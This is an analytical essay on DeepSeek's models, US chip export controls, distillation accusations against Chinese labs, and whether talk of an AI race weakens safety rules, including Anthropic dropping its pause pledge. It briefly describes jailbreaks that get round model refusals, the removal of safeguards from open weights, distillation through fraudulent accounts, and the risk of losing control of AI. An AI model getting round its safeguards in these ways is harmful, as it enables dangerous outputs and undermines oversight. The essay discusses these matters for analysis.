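Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied President Trump in person to lift the block on the H20 chip. He argued that America is better off if China depends on American chips than if China has none of them (Phenomenal World, 2025). The government later loosened its limits on the H200 too, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with individual review of licence applications. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the conditions include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there, and safeguards against unauthorised remote use. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect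 a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, and announced in November that it was no longer shipping them. At Amodei's figure of $20,000 a chip, those sales would amount to about 120,000 chips, or fewer if the H200 costs more. That single quarter of legal sales would be perhaps twice the number of chips DeepSeek reportedly owned in January 2025, but far fewer than millions.

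The US government was meanwhile trying to stop Chinese companies from using chips abroad. In May 2026 it reminded exporters that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary also needs a licence. According to Quartz (2026), the worry was that Chinese AI companies had bought Blackwells through operations in countries such as Malaysia. Companies could also get around the controls by renting time on chips in somebody else's data centre. Brookings had pointed this out in January 2025, and the Commerce Department issued a rule against it on 16 November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as a restriction on sales to third-party data centres.

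### DeepSeek V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, before the rental rule. In the release-day thread *DeepSeek v4*, jari_mustonen wrote that the model "runs entirely on Huawei chips" and that China now had its own complete set of AI technology. Another user, laurentiurad, disagreed: "Training still runs on NVIDIA chips." A third had asked DeepSeek's chatbot and got the answer that V4 used Nvidia chips, but a model's answers about the hardware it was trained on are unreliable.

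jari_mustonen's claim went too far. Chris McGuire, one of three experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, writes that DeepSeek optimised V4 for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. That says nothing about training. US officials have asserted that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells, and its V4 report, unlike the one on V3, doesn't name the training chips. The omission is suspicious but proves little, since DeepSeek might also keep quiet to protect a legal supplier. So laurentiurad was probably right, on evidence that nobody outside the US government can check.

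McGuire reads V4 as proof that the controls work. DeepSeek's paper puts the model about three to six months behind the best American ones, and he thinks the gap is really about seven months. Another commenter in impact_sy's thread, chenzhekl, had found a passage in the release notes where DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end computing power was limiting how many requests the larger version of V4 could handle, and that it expected to cut the price once Huawei's Ascend 950 arrived. This is the best public evidence that the controls hurt DeepSeek, because the company had commercial reasons not to admit the shortage. It also shows that DeepSeek planned to ease the shortage with Chinese chips, as the January commenters had predicted. It is less clear whether the controls caused the move to Chinese chips. One user credited the embargo with making China's industry more self-contained, while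 another replied that China "has gone domestic for everything as soon as it could".

Amodei had placed V3 7 to 10 months behind American models, so on McGuire's estimate the gap had barely changed in 16 months. This fits neither Brookings's suggestion that controls might be speeding China up nor the hope that they would leave it far behind. McGuire blames leaks, and thinks that closing them would give America a lead of years. But Fortune (2025) quotes Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report and also favours controls, as saying that a lead of more than "a year or two" was unrealistic even with extremely aggressive controls. McGuire's position is also hard to test, because he can take a weak Chinese model as evidence that the controls are working and a strong one as evidence that they need tightening. Opponents of controls have a similar problem, because they can credit every good Chinese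 model to scarcity.

Michael Horowitz, writing alongside McGuire, thought the size of the gap was "the wrong question". V4 was open and at least four times cheaper than its American competitors, and many countries will choose a model that is good enough and affordable. Chip controls can limit how many users DeepSeek serves directly, but they do much less to limit the use of a model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

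### Did DeepSeek copy?

In late January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but gave few details. OpenAI's terms forbid distilling its models to build competitors. Amodei took no position on the accusation and accepted DeepSeek's account of its training. In later exchanges with *Nature*'s referees, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's web data would have included AI-generated text.

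Copying can't explain much of R1's reasoning, since R1-Zero had no worked solutions to learn from and outsiders later got similar methods to work. o1 showed users only the final answer, so there was also little reasoning to copy. Distillation might have made V3 a better starting point, but no public evidence shows by how much.

Anthropic made a more detailed accusation a year later. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese labs had over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

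| Lab | Exchanges | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 80% |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | about 20% |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% |

Horowitz attributed all 16 million to DeepSeek, which is about a hundred times too many. Even so, 150,000 good samples would be a useful addition to the 800,000 used to train R1. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers for reinforcement learning, and suggest "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It describes the kinds of evidence it used but doesn't publish the records, and it is accusing a competitor.

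Many programmers had little sympathy for the American companies. In the V4 thread, during an argument over whether the model deserved to be called open source, one wrote that everyone, "even the hecking-wholesome safety-first Anthropic", trains on copyrighted work without permission. This is a fair charge of hypocrisy against companies that scraped the web and now complain about copying, but it isn't much of a defence of DeepSeek. Using fake accounts is deceptive regardless of what Anthropic did to authors, and an author with a grievance against Anthropic gains nothing when DeepSeek copies Claude. DeepSeek is at least consistent about copying, since it lets anyone distil R1.

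Imitating another lab's answers helps a lab stay only a few months behind at low cost, but it has to wait for the other lab's next model. During MiniMax's campaign, Anthropic released a new Claude model and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A model trained with Claude only as a grader can surpass Claude, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems doesn't require another lab's model at all, so a lab that copies today won't necessarily stay behind.

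Anthropic concludes that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because large-scale copying requires advanced chips. This is the least convincing part of its post. Claude runs on chips that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and fine-tuning on 150,000 answers takes very little computing power compared with training V3, though the graded kind of reinforcement learning needs more. Checking who opens an account would address the problem more directly, and Anthropic says it has also tightened those checks.

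### The blacklist and the House report

The White House accused mainly Chinese organisations of large-scale distillation the day before V4 came out. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations proposed barring the companies responsible from dollar transactions and putting them on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. In June 2026 Hacker News had a thread about Washington's delay in blacklisting DeepSeek. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' IT systems, as the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) announced.

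By then many American companies were using Chinese models, though often not DeepSeek's. In November the chairmen of two House committees published an investigation of the trend. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) repeats the copying charge, finding that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. It also acknowledges that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want.

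Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It also reports that the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

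The chairmen compare this with the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which later cost taxpayers billions to remove. The comparison holds for the cost of switching, but less well for spying, because Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of data reaching China. This arrangement would also weaken the sanctions that Brandt proposed. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer, so the developers would lose no income from either company if payments were cut off, and the companies would still have the weights.

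## Whether talk of a race weakens the case for AI safety

A week after DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the model showed Trump had been right to revoke the Biden administration's executive order on AI. The order had required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests. Sacks complained that it "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". This is a short form of the race argument, which has three premises:

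1. China will build powerful AI whatever America does.
2. China is close enough behind for an American delay to matter.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than hurried American development.

The conclusion drawn from talk of a race is that America should not slow down for safety. Safety means preventing disasters, such as an AI helping someone make a biological weapon or developers losing control of an AI.

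R1 is good evidence that China is close behind the US, since DeepSeek matched o1 about four months after OpenAI previewed it. It is much weaker evidence that China would have come this far if American labs had held back. OpenAI had already shown that training models to reason worked, so other labs knew what to try, and a lab that follows may slow down when the leader does. But R1-Zero learned to reason without another model's worked solutions, so American restraint would probably have delayed DeepSeek without stopping it.

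As for how bad a Chinese lead would be, no benchmark score bears on that. Suppose a safety measure lowers the probability of an AI disaster by $a$ but raises the probability of a Chinese lead by $c$. If the disaster would do harm $D$ and the Chinese lead harm $L$, the measure is worth having when

$$a \times D > c \times L.$$

If a safety measure cuts the risk of disaster by one percentage point and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by a tenth of a point, it is worth having unless the lead would be more than ten times as bad as the disaster. The expected harm from a Chinese lead has to include the chance that a careless Chinese developer causes the disaster itself. R1 gave people a reason to raise their estimate of how much a safety measure increases the chance of a Chinese lead. It provided very little evidence about how bad either outcome would be, or about how much the measure reduces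 the risk of disaster, which is mostly what people who disagree about AI safety disagree about.

### Objections in the thread on Amodei's essay

Amodei's case for chip controls is a version of the race argument, and some Hacker News commenters thought Cold War language like his could be self-fulfilling. If American leaders announce that they are racing for lasting dominance, Chinese leaders have a reason to race too, and American leaders can then point to the Chinese effort as proof that they were right.

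Commenters also worried about Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. A government that expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage has a reason to act before that happens, and attacking the chip factories would badly hurt America's AI industry. An attack would also hurt China and could start a much larger war, but the harm to China shrinks as it relies more on Huawei's chips. Amodei's plan requires China to accept permanent inferiority in the technology he considers decisive, and the commenters were right to ask why China would accept that.

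Others thought that a company founded on safety should be pressing for diplomacy instead. Commenters replied that China's military use of AI is a real danger, and that a world of several rival powers has historically been violent. Both fears are reasonable, but the historical argument compares settled arrangements of power, so it only partly answers the objection about Taiwan, which concerns the months when one side is about to win.

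Military AI is also dangerous in American hands, and a comparison with China should include the harm from its hurried use. In a June 2026 thread, the user culi wrote that the United States had used Claude, through the military's Maven system, to pick a girls' school in Iran as a target. Another user, SXX, replied that particular officers had chosen the site and failed to check it. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. If those officials are right, both users were partly right, although the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

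One commenter in the January thread complained that nobody was discussing the essay's most startling claim, that AI would be smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027. He got sceptical replies, but the forecast did deserve more attention, because the rest of the essay depends on it. A lead of a few months isn't worth a confrontation with China or much risk to safety if AI remains a useful office tool, but it matters enormously if Amodei is right, and so does whether anyone can control the result. There is still a year left in the forecast period, and AI has improved too quickly since January 2025 for anyone to dismiss the forecast without an argument.

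### Whether China is racing at all

The same dispute took place on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of AI. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects old predictions that China lacked the ability or the desire to compete, and accuses the forum's users of failing to admit their mistake. One prediction came from Connor Leahy, a campaigner against the AI race, who said on a podcast that there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries.

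Leahy replied that the prediction had been true when he made it. He wrote that only American companies were stoking the race then, and "now other actors have joined". He had been trying to stop people from bringing about a race by talking about it. He was at least trying to support the self-fulfilling objection with history, but the order of events doesn't show what caused them. Chinese companies could have joined because American politicians talked about a race, or because ChatGPT had shown them a market.

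Another user, garrison, denied that DeepSeek was evidence of a Chinese race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans can. He had earlier examined a 793-page American report after one of the commissioners behind it declared that China was racing towards AGI. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States race to build it. He distinguished a country's companies from its government, and thought that even the United States as a country wasn't racing, although some of its companies were.

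The post's author asked garrison what would change his mind. garrison suggested a dramatic step, such as a government moving large amounts of computing power into a project that it owned or directed. The author answered that China had "obviously caught up" whatever anyone called it. The two were arguing about different premises, since a company can catch up while its government has no plan to build AGI, and R1 is evidence only of catching up. garrison conceded that DeepSeek's success had made the Communist Party more interested.

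In June 2026, the Hacker News user sinuhe69 doubted that China saw AI as an ordinary technology, citing President Xi's meeting with technology bosses after R1, billions in state funding, the effort to make chips and a national reform of AI education. SXX replied that China would be building its own chips anyway, because America had cut off the supply. If so, we can't infer from the chip programme whether China is racing to AGI. coliveira went further and called the whole race a story that American founders tell to raise money.

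### What safety rules would cost

In his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks how much safety rules would slow America down. He considers laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. As he summarises them, they require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks, and report the results.

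Alexander puts the cost of such testing at about $25 million, based on the budgets of two non-profits that do similar work. He guesses that training a model of the GPT-6 generation costs at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI labs told him the real burden was about ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits. If America has ten times China's computing power, as he estimates, the combined 2% would reduce the largest model it could train from 10 times the size of China's best to about 9.8 times.

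His guess about training costs may be much too high, but the conclusion can survive that. If a training run cost only $1 billion, the $25 million would still be just 2.5%. It also helps to put the loss in days. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If computing power grows at a steady rate, a 2% loss shortens that lead by

$$\frac{\log 1.02}{\log 10} \approx 0.9\%,$$

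or between three and six days.

The weak point in Alexander's argument is that he converts everything into money, when the people at the labs were talking about complexity, staff and delay. Even inexpensive testing can take two months. McGuire estimated in April 2026 that China was about seven months behind, so a two-month delay would use up more than a quarter of the lead. The loss would be smaller if the lab trained its next model during the testing, but the length of the delay still matters in judging whether a safety rule would end America's lead.

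If America alone paused for seven months, it would lose its whole lead. Alexander says that even Pause AI, which he calls the most extreme organisation in the field, mainly asks for an international treaty. But he thinks a treaty that stopped only AI development would leave China better placed when it ended, because China is still working on its chips while America is building AI. The race argument is therefore a serious objection to America pausing alone, but a weak objection to the laws American legislators have passed.

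Alexander isn't sure that safety rules would slow America down relative to China. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased weights, and better security keeps out Chinese spies as well as containing dangerous models. Safety campaigners also want chips that report their location, which would make smuggling harder. Alexander thinks chip sales to China threaten the American lead far more than any of these rules, and notes that Sacks, who opposes safety regulation because of China, also worked to loosen the chip controls.

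A race can weaken safety without changing any law. After praising R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would "pull up some releases". Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had objected to comparisons of R1's cost with o1's, took him to mean that OpenAI would go faster and take fewer precautions. OpenAI released o3-mini that same week, but it had announced the model in December, so the release is poor evidence that R1 made the company hurry. Competition still gives companies an incentive to rush, and outsiders seldom see which tests a company has cut short.

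Mowshowitz compared the mood to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. He supported export controls but found Amodei's essay alarming, because Anthropic's founders had said they wanted to make AI safe. He also argued that safety work helps a country win the race, since nobody can sensibly give the most valuable tasks to a system they can't trust.

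### The suspicion that safety warnings protect a market

Many programmers suspect that AI companies talk about danger to keep competitors out. In the release thread, *DeepSeek-R1*, jstummbillig wrote that software has no built-in moat, which was "fantastic for the world" as long as somebody would pay for the original research. HeatrayEnjoyer wasn't so sure, and thought the least of the possible harms was a dystopia worse than *1984*. rtsil replied that such a dystopia was "far more likely" if one company could control all the language models. CuriouslyC expected it to come instead from a one-party government allied with rich technology companies.

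They were worried about different harms. DeepSeek's release adds to open competition, which makes it harder for one company to decide what everybody may ask. But it does nothing to stop a terrorist from misusing a model, and DeepSeek can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Which danger is larger depends on how capable the models are. For a model like R1, rtsil had the better case, because one company's control over models of that ability was a more immediate problem than a catastrophe. That may not be true for a model that can design a pathogen.

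The suspicion became more specific in September 2025, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In a small thread titled *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* (skadamat, 2025), rany_ called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour. bko asked sarcastically why a giant company would want rules that raise everyone's costs. The mechanism is plausible, since $25 million of testing would be a small expense for Anthropic but would ruin a start-up.

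A third commenter, Leary, began quoting the bill's definition of a "large frontier developer", and that definition is the best reply to the other two. SB 53's heaviest duties fall only on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over $10^{26}$ operations. Training V3 took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, roughly a thirtieth of that. The law would not apply at all to a start-up that repeated DeepSeek's achievement in California, so it would do little to protect Anthropic from such a competitor.

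Anthropic still has some self-interest here, since it gains from chip controls. But a warning can be both profitable and true, and testing whether it is true means examining the danger. Knowing who gains is a good reason to check a company's evidence more carefully, but commenters often stopped at who gains and didn't look at the evidence.

### "Notes on DeepSeek"

In June 2026 Hacker News users discussed a visitor's account of DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou, which vinhnx had linked to in *Notes on DeepSeek*. The visitor then deleted the text, but another user pasted it into the thread. It described an unmarked 12-storey building and a company of 300 people. DeepSeek's heads of data and infrastructure said they were content to stay about six months behind the Americans. They weren't at all worried about a hostile AI taking over, and kept returning to job losses among young people. When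 asked, they said DeepSeek didn't do red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour.

Several commenters liked China's apparent calm about AI. One found it refreshing that China seemed to treat AI as "just another technology", and chvid praised Chinese labs for worrying about youth employment and the disruption of higher education, which chvid considered the correct problems. slopinthebag noticed that Amodei had called for regulation on the same day. He had expected the Chinese to be more cautious than the Americans, and concluded from their calm that Amodei was "probably just pushing for regulatory capture", though he allowed that Amodei might be sincere.

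The inference is weak. Two managers talking to foreign visitors are a tiny sample, and adampunk thought that DeepSeek had stage-managed the visit. DeepSeek has commercial reasons to sound relaxed, just as Anthropic does to sound worried. Alexander names DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as a notable exception to the general Chinese disbelief in superintelligence. Even if everyone at the company were sincerely calm, sincere people can disagree about a risk that nobody has measured well. If DeepSeek really did no red teaming, its calm would be even weaker evidence, because its staff wouldn't have looked for the danger.

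DeepSeek's publications suggest that it does look for at least some dangers. In the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues report testing the model on public and in-house safety benchmarks and in many languages. They also red-teamed it, in the ordinary sense of the term, by trying jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. They rate R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and better when DeepSeek adds its external filter. They warn that a jailbroken R1 can give workable plans for making explosives, and that anyone can remove the protections from a public model by further training.

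So the visitor's account and the paper conflict, unless the managers meant something narrower, perhaps testing by outside experts who spend weeks probing an unreleased model. DeepSeek may also have stopped testing after R1, or a head of infrastructure may not know about the tests. The published tests mostly concern harmful answers to users and barely cover whether a model might act against its developer's wishes. They therefore offer little support for the comfortable attitude to an AI takeover, but their existence means the deleted account doesn't prove that DeepSeek ignores safety.

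The visitor also wrote that China regulates how companies use models in software and services, rather than regulating the models directly. rany_ had proposed the same approach for America. It suits dangers that arise when a company offers a service, such as a biased hiring tool, but would do little to stop someone who downloads the weights to commit a crime.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

A year after R1, Anthropic gave the clearest example of competition weakening a safety promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied each level of AI ability to a set of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026.

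Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, though passing them didn't prove that it was high. One company might also be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting weights against the most capable state hackers. And governments had moved slowly because the political climate had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth".

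An executive was blunter, telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Mowshowitz read the new policy the same way in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has released one first. The policy itself, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

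Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention China, and the company's closest competitors are American. The reasoning has the same structure as the race argument, with OpenAI and Google in China's place. In both cases, the argument is that stopping alone achieves nothing because the others will go ahead anyway. It is therefore hard to blame DeepSeek for the decision, except to the extent that R1 helped turn Washington's attention from safety to winning.

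On Hacker News, one commenter compared Anthropic to a company that starts kicking puppies because its rivals do. Another thought Anthropic was valuable enough to keep its principles and might attract customers by doing so. A third accepted the description but wrote that competition punishes companies that behave well, which is why governments make safety, environmental and anti-fraud rules.

The third commenter had the best answer, and Anthropic would largely agree with it. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. But Sacks argues that America can't regulate because of China, so the companies wait for the government and the government cites China. Rules as light as the ones Alexander describes would bind all the large American developers at once and shorten their lead by days. They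 wouldn't replace the promise to stop that Anthropic gave up, which is much harder to keep than a promise to test and report. Anthropic's new policy still describes the stricter safeguards, but as recommendations for the whole industry.
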